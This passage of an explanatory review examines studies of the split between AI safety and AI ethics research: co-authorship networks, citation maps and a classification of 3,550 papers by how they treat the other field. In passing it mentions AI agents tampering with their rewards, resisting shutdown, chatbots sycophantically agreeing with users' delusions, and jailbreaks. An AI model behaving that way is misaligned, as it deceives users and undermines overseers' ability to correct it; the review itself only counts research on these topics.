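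To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller wrote two lists of search terms, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. "Reward hacking" and "existential risk" are on the safety list, and "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing" are on the ethics list. In a trial on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the terms found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also matched many unrelated ones. So they had a language model go through the roughly 11,800 papers that matched and keep only those whose main contribution was to safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

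Roytburg and Miller used the language model to choose which papers to keep, but classified each paper by the search terms it matched. A paper's score is the number of safety terms it matches divided by the total number of terms it matches. A score of 1 means the paper is pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between means mixed. For example, an abstract that contains "jailbreaking", "guardrails" and "hate speech" scores two-thirds, so it is mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They scored authors in the same way, based on their papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

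### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal work on safety, and Dee, Eli and Fay work on ethics. Each has written with both colleagues in their own field, and Cal and Dee have also written a paper together, which makes seven co-authorship ties.

Homophily is the share of ties that join people of the same group. Here it is six out of seven, or 86%. For safety alone it is 75%, because three of the four ties involving a safety author join two safety authors. The figure for ethics is also 75%. The overall figure is higher because the tie between Cal and Dee, the only one between the groups, is included in both groups' calculations but counted only once in the total.

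The shortest path between two people is the one with the fewest ties, or hops. Ana reaches Fay in three hops, through Cal and Dee. Five of the nine pairs with one author from each side are within two hops. Cal and Dee are the bridge authors. If Cal left research, Ana and Ben would have no path to anyone in ethics.

A null model shows what these numbers would be if group membership made no difference. Roytburg and Miller use two. One, the label shuffle, keeps every tie in place and assigns the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. In the small network, any two people then have a 40% chance of sharing a label, so homophily averages 40%. Of the 20 possible assignments, two give 86%: the real one and the one with the two labels swapped. Random labels would therefore produce a network this divided one time in ten, which is too often to prove that group membership matters among these six people.

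The rewiring model keeps each person's label and number of co-authors but changes who those co-authors are. If Ana–Ben and Dee–Eli become Ana–Dee and Ben–Eli, only four of the seven co-author ties are still within a group, so homophily falls to 57%.

### What the large network looks like

Overall homophily in the real network was 83.1%, while the figures for safety and ethics were 73.5% and 68.2%. Each null model produced figures this high less than 1% of the time.

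Of the 4,564 authors, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed. If ties formed at random and every author had the same number, about 38% of ties would join two authors from the same group (0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51²). Without the mixed authors, the shares become 55% and 45%, and the figure rises to about 51%. Both figures are rough because real authors differ greatly in how many ties they have, but the observed 83.1% is well above both.

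The evidence on paths is weaker. Within five hops, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. They present this as confirmation of the schism, but their full figures are less clear:

| Pairs who can reach each other | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 hops | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Within 5 hops | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
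| Within 7 hops | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics author is more likely to be within five hops of a randomly chosen safety author than of another ethics author. The main difference in the table is that safety researchers are more densely connected to one another. Within seven hops, the share of cross-group pairs that are connected is only one percentage point below the average for same-group pairs, a difference that is not statistically significant.

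The 21.5% benchmark may also be too high. Averaging the three observed figures for five hops, weighted by the sizes of the two pure groups, gives about 18.6%. The most likely explanation is that the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more contacts. If so, the real shortfall is less than two points rather than almost five.

### Half the authors are on both sides

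Under these definitions, Cal and Dee in the small network cannot both be pure, because their joint paper counts towards both their scores. Dee is not a pure ethics author if the paper matches a safety term, and Cal is not a pure safety author if it matches only ethics terms. In the large network, too, a pure safety author can never share a paper with a pure ethics author, so a count limited to pure authors would find no cross-group ties and give a homophily of 100%.

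The 83.1% must therefore include mixed authors, whom the calculation assigned to one side or the other. The arithmetic supports this, because group figures of 73.5% and 68.2% give exactly 83.1% overall if there are only two sides. So by their own definitions, Roytburg and Miller cannot be right that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one field. They have published their code, so other researchers can check how it sorted the mixed authors.

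This choice can change the result a lot, even with the same people and papers. Suppose Cal and Dee's paper matched only safety terms, which makes Dee a mixed author. Homophily is then 86% if Dee counts as an ethics author, 100% if Dee is left out, and 57% if mixed authors form a third group.

Among repeat authors, 51% are mixed, compared with about 9% of authors with one paper. Repeat authors can be mixed because they wrote a mixed paper or because their papers belong to different communities. If only mixed papers made authors mixed, about 18% of those with exactly two papers would be mixed. If they picked their papers at random from the whole collection, about 59% would be. These benchmarks are rough because both figures rise for people with more papers. But if no one wrote papers in different communities, the typical repeat author would need about seven papers to bring the share up to 51%,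 which is unlikely in a collection where 78% of authors have just one.

Roytburg and Miller found a similar pattern in a second network, which links papers that share an author. Homophily was 71.2% overall but only 46.5% for safety, which means that more than half of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper. A few prolific people can create many of these links, since someone with ten papers on each side produces a hundred links between the sides. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily for safety rose to 62.0%. Even so, many of the people in the network write papers on both sides.

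The comparison to chance has another problem. A joint paper helps to label both of its authors, so co-authors will tend to match even if nobody prefers to work with their own side. Suppose a coin toss decided the topic of every paper, and two co-authors each had one other paper. If a coin toss also settled each tie, they would get the same label 62.5% of the time rather than 50%. The label shuffle misses this because it ignores which papers the labels came from. A fairer test would shuffle the topics among the papers and then relabel the authors. The 83.1% would probably still be above chance, but by less.

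### How far the search terms create the divide

Some of the terms on the safety list are very broad, including "interpretability", "explainability", "distributional shift", "testing" and "validation". A fairness paper that mentions testing a method would count as mixed, which makes the communities look closer than they are. An engineer who makes image classifiers more reliable in fog would count as a safety researcher. This probably makes the communities look further apart, because that engineer has no particular reason to work with anyone in AI ethics.

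Silva and Oduro provide a check on this by matching 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers with their own classification. That classification limits safety to work on highly capable systems and puts general work on robustness and explanation in a separate "reliability" class.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
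| Safety (1,882 papers) | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability (344 papers) | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two classifications largely agree about ethics but hardly at all about safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included robustness to distributional shift among its five problems, so there is precedent for a broad definition of safety. But even if every reliability paper counts as safety, about a third of the "safety" papers belong to neither field. Some of them use safety vocabulary in another sense. For example, in "conservative" reinforcement learning, a program avoids actions that its data do not cover.

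The 83.1% thus measures how often fairness and accountability researchers write with a wide range of machine-learning researchers, only some of whom belong to the AI safety community. Running the same analysis on the 27.3% would be a better test of the quarrel. Alignment researchers might be even more isolated from ethics than robustness researchers are, or they might be less isolated, since alignment and ethics researchers both care about what AI does to society.

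Publication venues are better evidence of the distance between the communities, and they don't depend on the broad definition. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of the safety papers they studied appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences, and only 63 at FAccT, AIES and a third, smaller ethics conference. Ethics researchers also publish at the general conferences, and the share of their papers at the ethics venues fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. A safety researcher could find an ethics co-author at NeurIPS, but few safety researchers present at FAccT.

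The most important missing comparison is with other fields. People write papers with their supervisors, students and colleagues, who usually work on the same topics. Researchers in computer vision and in machine translation probably have high homophily too, without any schism between them. The null models show only that the pattern is not random. If two neighbouring subfields with no history of conflict also scored around 83%, specialisation would be enough to explain the result. If they scored 60%, the quarrel, or something else that keeps safety and ethics apart, would have to explain the difference.

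### Are the bridges fragile?

Roytburg and Miller's other main claim is that contact between the camps depends on a few people. They ranked authors by number of co-authors and measured what share of the shortest paths between safety and ethics ran through those at the top. The top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. They conclude that the link between the fields is tenuous and could break if a few central people left.

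But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled among the authors, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths between the two groups. Only about five percentage points of the original share therefore have to do with safety and ethics. The rest arises because a small number of people in the network have a very large number of co-authors. The difference from the rewired network, where the top 1% carried 38.3%, is larger, but it reflects the fact that real co-authorship depends more on hubs than random co-authorship does, which would be true of most sciences.

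The removal test adds less than it seems to. After Roytburg and Miller took out the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, and they describe this as extreme fragility. It also fell to zero in both null models. Removing 100 people from the top of a list removes the first 46, and people who are no longer in the network cannot carry any paths. The figures for the top 5% are more useful:

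| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

After 200 removals, the measure falls by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties. The real network therefore decays more slowly than both null models in these figures, although Roytburg and Miller write that it decays far faster. The measure is the share of surviving paths that run through the top authors, so it could fall even if just as many safety and ethics authors could still reach each other. A direct test of fragility would count the pairs that are no longer connected by any path.

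One result does support the idea of bridge authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected people, overall homophily rose from 83.1% to 89.7% after 200 removals and 90.7% after 400. The people with the most co-authors therefore also collaborate across the fields most often, and recruiting more such people would presumably bring the fields closer together. But removing 400 people, almost 9% of the network, raised homophily by less than eight points, which does not suggest that the connection between the fields is fragile.

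### AI safety on its own

A smaller study, *What holds AI safety together?*, covers only safety researchers. Doctoral students in social science picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand and mapped their 1,815 authors and 363 institutions. They started with landmark papers and added others from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, social media and searches for prominent researchers. They then compared their list with expert reading lists, including one from the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

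More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. The researchers measured each author's betweenness, which is how often that person lies on the shortest path between two others. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter with the highest betweenness. Most of them had moved mid-career, often between a university and a company. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked well below the leading universities in centrality, because their staff write mostly with one another.

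The students also calculated assortativity, which is similar to homophily but adjusted for chance. It is 1 if institutions collaborate only with their own type and 0 if type makes no difference. The result was 0.087, so companies, universities and nonprofits collaborated across types almost as often as chance would predict. The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power while keeping their independence.

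This network contains no comparison group from AI ethics, so it cannot measure the gap between the camps. But it suggests that AI safety itself depends on a small number of brokers, which helps in interpreting Roytburg and Miller's results. If the field normally depends on a few brokers, then finding them between safety and ethics is not evidence that relations between the two are unusually weak.

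The way the students chose papers probably makes the field look more connected than it is. Searching for other work by prominent people adds papers by authors who are already in the network, and with an average of at least nine authors per paper, a few shared names are enough to connect everyone. Readers who commented on the study added that training programmes such as MATS pair junior researchers with mentors from elsewhere. If the juniors list their universities on the resulting papers, universities will seem more central than they are. One commenter estimated that including papers from such programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. The students agreed that a larger and less selective collection would be an important check.

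### What citations can add

Co-authorship misses some of the influence between fields, because people can learn a great deal from a field without writing a paper with anyone in it. Citations would capture some of that influence, but Roytburg and Miller decided against using them because a citation may signal agreement, criticism or mere politeness. They accept that their results could miss ideas that spread through reading. *What holds AI safety together?* also considers citations, but finds no convincing way to compare a recent paper with one that has had years to collect them.

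*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), the most relevant citation study, comes from the ethics side. It maps the citations among the FAccT conference's early papers, the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, and uses an algorithm to divide this network into communities with many citations inside them and few between them.

The algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of links inside communities minus the share expected if the same papers, each with the same number of links, were connected at random. In the six-author network, 86% of ties stay inside the two groups and the expected share is 50%, so modularity is about 0.36. Citations also have a direction. A famous paper citing an obscure one is more surprising than the reverse and is a stronger sign that they cover the same subject, so Laufer and colleagues used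 a version of modularity that gives such citations more weight.

The ten largest communities covered the social sciences and accountability, fairness in machine learning, explainability, bias in language data, bias in computer vision, privacy and security, recommender systems, online search and news, racial disparities, and the ways people game algorithms. None was about AI safety or alignment. This is consistent with the two fields rarely citing each other, but it is weak evidence, because the more complete of the two databases stopped in 2020, when ten leading conferences published only 34 safety papers between them, by Silva and Oduro's count. A few dozen citations to such papers could easily fall within a community with another name, such as explainability.

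On the safety side, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) looks at work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective. Toner and Acharya searched a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which groups papers by their citations. They began with 42 clusters, discarded the irrelevant ones after reading titles and abstracts, and kept eight, containing 15,197 papers. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a car read it as a speed limit sign.

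In 2021, technical safety research was spread over several citation communities. Researchers working on adversarial examples mostly cited one another, as did those working on reward learning. If the parts of safety had separate literatures, a gap between safety and ethics would not be unusual. Toner and Acharya defined safety as technical work and left out legal, political and social research, so their study doesn't show how often safety papers cite ethics papers. They also found a less technical cluster about the risks and future of AI, which would be a natural place to look for such citations.

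*Who cares about trust?*, a related study from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, searched for research on "trustworthy AI" and describes eighteen clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers matched the search terms. But CSET reports that the terms "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" were widely scattered across AI research, which is a further reason to doubt that searching for such words finds a community of researchers who read each other's work.

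ETO now maintains the map. According to its documentation, the map sorts hundreds of millions of publications into nearly 92,000 clusters by their citations and the similarity of their text. Two groups that use the same words could therefore share a cluster without citing each other. ETO also publishes totals for AI safety, using its own definition because no accepted one existed. It counts 646 safety articles from Carnegie Mellon University for 2019–2024, with an average of 90.3 citations each. These figures don't show whether any of the citations came from ethics researchers.

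Weak citation between the camps might also be part of a wider pattern in AI research. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mainly mathematics and computer science. Safety researchers who don't cite the social sciences may be following the habits of AI research in general rather than avoiding AI ethics.

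None of these studies counts how often safety papers cite ethics papers, or vice versa. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two literatures most closely, but they worked from titles and abstracts and left links between the communities for others to study. Claims that the communities do not read each other therefore rest on co-authorship, shared or missing vocabulary, and what people say about themselves.

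The missing study would not be hard to do. A reader commenting on *What holds AI safety together?* noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Someone could count how many of those appeared at FAccT or AIES, and how many safety papers cite the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Comparing both numbers with citations between two other neighbouring fields would show whether they are unusually low. Reading a sample of the citing passages would show whether the authors use the other side's work, argue with it or only list it.

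## What 3,550 ethics and safety papers say about risks and about each other

To look for common ground between the fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers by the risks and remedies they cover. In a revised version from October 2026, they also used a language model to classify how each paper treats the other field. The two fields share many subjects, but 95.4% of the papers contain little or nothing about the other field, and under 1% openly confront it.

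### How they chose the papers

The ethics side consists of everything FAccT and AIES have published since 2018, except proposals for talks and workshops. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined the 383 papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), with 1,397 more from the websites of 35 labs and from individual researchers.

For that review they had searched two large databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following up references from 11 influential papers. They discarded most of these after reading them. The largest remaining group dealt with noise and outliers, for example a classifier that makes mistakes because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes the few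 papers on superintelligence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering of aircraft and power stations, and that equating it with existential risk is a mistake. Doing so puts off researchers who want safe systems but don't fear extinction. It also misleads the public about what the field does, and people who doubt forecasts of extinction may come to resist safety measures in general.

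The search terms helped produce this result. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it tolerates bad data, so a search for that word will find many papers about noise and outliers. The search also stopped in November 2023 and left out forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. The review establishes that a great deal of research on safe AI has nothing to do with extinction, but it doesn't measure how the people who call themselves the AI safety community divide their time.

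The 35 labs brought in more of that community, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models. But they also include Google Research and Meta, and some of the papers are hard to recognise as safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh illustrate their categories with papers picked at random. Their example for malicious deepfakes is an OpenAI method for generating images in very few steps, and their example for low system performance is a program that processes long documents by storing their gist. Nobody would expect either paper to discuss AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network had the same weakness, because its safety side contains a lot of general machine learning.

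### Separate and shared concerns

One of the two researchers labelled every paper by hand from its title and abstract, choosing up to three categories of risk and up to three of remedy. Nearly half of the ethics papers (843) were labelled as dealing with bias in automated decisions. The most common label among the safety papers was "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282. Far fewer papers dealt with the dangers that make headlines, with 37 on AI that improves itself, 34 on agents that resist being shut down and 21 on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

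The subjects that critical scholars favour were also rare, even at the ethics conferences. Corporate capture of regulation came up in 75 papers, algorithmic management and surveillance of workers in 22, the abuse of data workers in 16 and the energy use of AI in 14. Silva and Oduro found these subjects similarly rare when they used a language model to sort a different collection, so one person's labelling habits are unlikely to explain the low counts.

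Some concerns belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers say much about climate inequity, data collected without consent, or what people can do when a program turns them down. Only safety researchers say much about agents that tamper with their own rewards, or models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. The two fields also propose different remedies. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics papers on this method.

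To find the overlaps, the annotator labelled each paper a second time with the categories of both fields available. An ethics paper that received a safety label, or the reverse, counted as evidence of a shared concern. The counts from the first round already suggest where the fields come close:

| Subject | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of usable explanations or of interpretability | 152 | 132 |
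| Unreliable or inflated benchmarks | 46 | 123 |
| Learning people's values or preferences | 114 | 122 |
| Audits (for safety, also risk assessments) | 153 | 150 |

Flawed benchmarks are one problem that AI safety and AI ethics share. If a medical chatbot scores 95% on exam questions that were in its training data, a hospital can learn very little from the score. A safety researcher would worry that nobody knows what the chatbot can do. An ethics researcher would worry that it may give bad advice to some groups of patients despite a good average score. Both need a test that measures what it is supposed to measure.

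Ethics researchers mostly want explanations that help after something has gone wrong, so that a rejected applicant can contest the decision or someone can be held to account, whereas safety researchers want to understand the system well enough to prevent the failure. An engineer's diagram of a network's inner workings would do little to help the applicant contest the decision.

Ethics and safety researchers also share a concern about gaps in governance, including the lack of common standards and of coordination between countries. This overlap partly depends on how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up their lists of risks. The ethics list includes missing coordination, conflicting jurisdictions and gaps in liability, but the safety list has no equivalent. A safety paper about weak regulation could therefore only receive an ethics label, which made it look as if it crossed between fields. Safety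 researchers have long written about governance and might regard it as part of their own subject.

The language of the two fields also seems to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers has risen, mostly because safety papers have become more like the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. Another likely reason is that both fields now study chatbots, whereas in 2018 ethics researchers often studied court decisions and safety researchers often studied simulated robots. Comparing only papers about the same kind of system would help separate a change of subject from a change of outlook.

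### Four ways to treat the other field

Researchers who study the same subjects may still ignore one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four modes of engagement. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they refuse to discuss the differences or withdraw from the discussion. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share a conference or a report but pursue separate agendas. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and look for problems they can work on together.

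To sort the papers into these modes, the language model scored each one from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper gets 1 if it never discusses them, 2 if it mentions the other field in passing, 3 if the discussion is a major part of the paper and 4 if it is the main topic. Integration measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper gets 1 if it stays within one field, 2 if it only uses elements of both, 3 if it argues that the concerns are connected and 4 if it builds a joint framework. Scores below 3 count as low.

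| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Only 91 of the 3,555 papers discuss the other field at any length, and almost two-thirds of those try to bridge the two. Confrontation is more common in ethics papers (26 papers, or 1.48%) than in safety papers (6, or 0.34%). Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field or its literature. Nobody has counted citations between the fields, so these are the best available figures on whether researchers in each field read the other's work. They suggest that safety researchers are more likely to acknowledge ethics research than ethics researchers are to acknowledge safety research.

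The word "disengagement" makes the 95.4% sound worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, but their measure also counts papers that simply don't mention the other field. They told the model to give a paper the lowest engagement score if it merely covers the other field's topics. One of their examples of a disengaged paper develops a statistical test for whether a ranking of job candidates could have come from a fair process, and it has no reason to discuss loss of control. They also observe that disengaged papers tend to be narrow technical or empirical work. Some of the safety papers predate FAccT and AIES, and could hardly have engaged with a field that was only just forming.

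A fairer measure would cover only papers that had reason to mention the other field, such as those about which AI risks deserve funding or regulation. If most of these didn't mention it either, "refusal" would be a reasonable word, but if most discussed it, specialisation would explain nearly all of the 95.4%.

The scores also fit the other modes imperfectly. A paper counts as radical confrontation if it discusses the other field at length without integrating the two, even if it is polite. Coexistence is supposed to mean pursuing separate agendas, but a paper needs a high integration score to count as coexistence, so it must argue for a connection between the fields' concerns or build a joint framework.

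Huang and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should not be the only ones to decide how a language model behaves. They asked members of the public to propose and vote on principles for a model, then trained one on those principles. This combines the ethics field's interest in participation with a safety technique. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify the paper as coexistence because it doesn't discuss the safety field's main concerns. But researchers who solve a problem together without mentioning the dispute between the fields may do more to end it than those who write about the need for cooperation. Counting papers like this one as cooperative gives 131 cooperative papers, four times as many as the confrontational ones.

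### Where the engaged papers meet

Papers that engage with the other field do so mostly on values and governance, and almost never on technical robustness. They tend to argue that alignment is a matter of whose values a system follows and who has the power to decide. Varshney, for instance, wrote in 2024 that the values in a language model should come from the communities that will use it. Others address the split directly. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned in 2020 that sorting research into "near-term" and "long-term" creates confusion and conflict, and Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that the two sides cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views.

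The fields rarely overlap on robustness and resistance to attack, the largest area of safety research on remedies. This is somewhat surprising, because robustness and fairness can be mathematically close. A lending model that rejects an applicant because one irrelevant number in the file changed slightly is not robust. It is also unfair by a standard definition, because it treats two nearly identical people differently. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi used this connection in 2024 to combine fairness, robustness and causal reasoning in a single measure.

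The scoring rules hide some of the technical overlap between the fields. The model was instructed to count a fairness metric combined with a robustness technique as integration only if the paper also presented them as the concerns of two fields. The label for fairness under distribution shift was given to 78 ethics papers, and distribution shift is one of Amodei and colleagues' five safety problems. These papers counted as disengaged unless they also mentioned the safety field's concerns. So the fields share technical problems, but researchers who work on them seldom say so.

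Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model analyse the full texts of the 163 papers outside disengagement. It built up a list of risks and remedies as it read and recorded whether each paper endorsed, contested, qualified or merely described them. Some of the results, as shares of the papers in each mode, are:

| Subject | Coexistence | Confrontation | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety measures | 67% | 47% | 59% |
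| Values that people and AI do not share | 42% | 38% | 34% |
| Neglect of the social setting | 29% | 34% | 37% |
| Bias and discrimination | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Catastrophic and existential risk | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| Misleading claims about AI | 6% | 31% | 10% |
| Exploitation of workers | 0% | 16% | 2% |

Technical measures come up often, but many papers discuss them to argue that they are not enough on their own. Surprisingly, catastrophic or existential risk is a central subject in only about one in eight of these papers, and it is about as common in bridging papers as in confrontational ones. The confrontational papers stand out for their interest in hype and, to a lesser extent, labour. Both are subjects of critical AI, so some of this confrontation may come from critical scholars who publish at the ethics conferences. The numbers are small, though, as 16% of 32 papers is five papers.

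The confrontational papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote also point to a dispute about what AI can do. One ethics paper calls loss of control an "extremely premature set of concerns" because the technology would first have to work. Another warns policymakers against "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". The safety examples are milder and hardly concern the ethics community. One rejects building machines that reason morally, which few researchers at FAccT are trying to do. Another disputes philosophers' claim that language models cannot have beliefs. Only six safety papers are confrontational, so these two make up a third of them.

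Of the 1,254 stances that the model recorded, only 17 (1.36%) contest a risk or a remedy. Even if each came from a different confrontational paper, 15 of the 32 confrontational papers would not contest anything outright, which is odd for papers that are supposedly trying to discredit the other side.

This figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the categories make disagreement hard to see. "Misleading claims about AI capabilities and safety" is listed as a risk, so a paper that accuses safety researchers of hype endorses that risk and counts as agreeing. The same happens when a paper calls for a "critical examination of AI concepts and narratives". The 17 stances are therefore best read as a minimum. A better count would record whom each paper criticises as well as what it supports. The low figure does fit the larger pattern that few academics deny the other side's risks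 outright, but the stances don't capture disagreement about which risks should come first.

### Five areas for joint work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two communities to start from shared problems and set aside their philosophical differences for now. They identify at least five areas where the fields' methods already overlap.

Safety and ethics researchers both study how AI systems learn human values. Safety researchers try to infer what people want from their behaviour or from their ratings of a model's answers. Ethics researchers ask which people get to supply the ratings, and what to do when they disagree. A company that trains a chatbot has to answer both kinds of question, and Huang and colleagues' experiment with public input is one way to do so.

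The second area is misuse and auditing. Safety researchers have done far more work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, but ethics researchers have begun to study them too. Hussain, Zhao and Vincent, for example, examined jailbreaks that make language models produce health misinformation. Ethics researchers have more experience auditing systems for bias. The results of a bias audit could be included in the "safety cases" that safety researchers are developing, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Audits are also among the measures that both camps have supported in legislation.

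Both fields study how people interact with AI, though safety researchers pay more attention to agents that act alone or deal with other agents. When a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user's delusions, safety researchers call this sycophancy and look for its cause in training that rewards pleasing answers, while ethics researchers would study the user's emotional dependence on the chatbot. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 5 safety papers on sycophancy and 17 ethics papers on emotional dependence, so neither field had done much work on these topics by mid-2025.

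Interpretability tools are a more technical link between safety and ethics research. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler features that a person can try to name. Safety researchers use it to identify which concepts a model has learned, and ethics researchers use it to find bias in how the model represents people. A team looking for signs of deception could use the same tool to check whether a hiring model uses applicants' gender.

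The case for joint work is weakest in the last area, mathematical theory. Ethics researchers study the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, while safety researchers try to describe the behaviour of agents in general. Both use decision theory. Guo and colleagues, for instance, used it at FAccT in 2024 to measure how far people rely on AI advice. But using the same mathematics does not mean the two groups have a problem in common.

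None of this proves that joint work would produce better results than two specialised fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that some goals of the two fields may be incompatible, and that a search for common ground will tend to overlook those goals. They add that confrontation can be useful where a compromise would only help companies look responsible.

### How reliable are the scores?

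Human annotators checked the language model's scores on 272 papers. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The two kappas were 0.48 and 0.38 at first, conventionally called moderate and fair agreement. They rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after the annotators had seen the model's reasons.

Rare categories may explain part of the low initial agreement. Suppose two people each mark 5 of 100 papers as engaged, but only 2 of those papers are the same. They agree on 94 papers, but because they mark nearly every paper as disengaged, chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5, and kappa is only 0.37. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four studies with few positive labels in which human coders agreed more than 85% of the time but scored below 0.45 on a similar measure. Because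 people also disagree with one another, a low kappa is not necessarily due to errors by the model.

The later increase is harder to accept as evidence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 people labelled excerpts from community conversations. Only some of them saw a language model's suggested labels. Those who did weren't any faster, but they felt more confident and adopted many of the suggestions. Grading the model against these people's labels significantly raised its measured performance, although its answers were the same.

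Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's annotators may have had better reasons for changing their minds. The model had to support its scores with short quotations, and in a long paper it may have found a passage that a tired reader had missed. To test whether the model was correcting the annotators or only persuading them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could have given them equally fluent reasons for a wrong score on some of the papers. If the annotators had accepted those too, the higher kappas would be little evidence that the scores had become more accurate.

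A blind check avoids the problem. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people coded 200 written responses without seeing the model's labels, and their kappas with the model were 0.91 and 0.80. Coding those responses was probably easier than judging how an entire paper relates to another field, but the same procedure would work for papers. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) describes a stricter test for cases where people and the model disagree, in which an independent expert compares their labels without knowing who produced them.

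These doubts matter most for the small categories. The finding that most papers say little about the other field would hold even if the model had made many mistakes. But if the model wrongly moved just 1% of the disengaged papers into another mode, that would be about 34 papers, more than the whole radical confrontation category. Several experts could read all 32 confrontational papers and all 59 bridging ones, which would settle whether they are classified correctly better than any kappa could.

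### Arguments that took place elsewhere

The collection leaves out most of the places where the communities argue. It has no social media posts, press articles or blog posts, including those on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It also has none of the journals and books in which critical scholars publish much of their work, such as the journal that published Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper. Hostility is therefore probably more common than the 32 papers suggest, at least on the critical side.

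Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out some work that tries to combine the two fields. They excluded self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work because they found it unclear what the term means in practice, but researchers who use the term, such as Lazar and Nelson, are often trying to bring the fields together. Adding both kinds of missing work would probably raise the counts of both confrontation and bridging, and nobody knows which would rise more.

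## What AI researchers at large worry about

Most AI researchers work in neither ethics nor safety. Silva and Oduro found that the two fields together produced only about 9% of the papers at ten leading conferences. Both camps want the support of the other researchers, because a government will probably act differently if it hears that AI researchers fear extinction than if it hears that they worry about fake news. Each claim has a large survey to support it.

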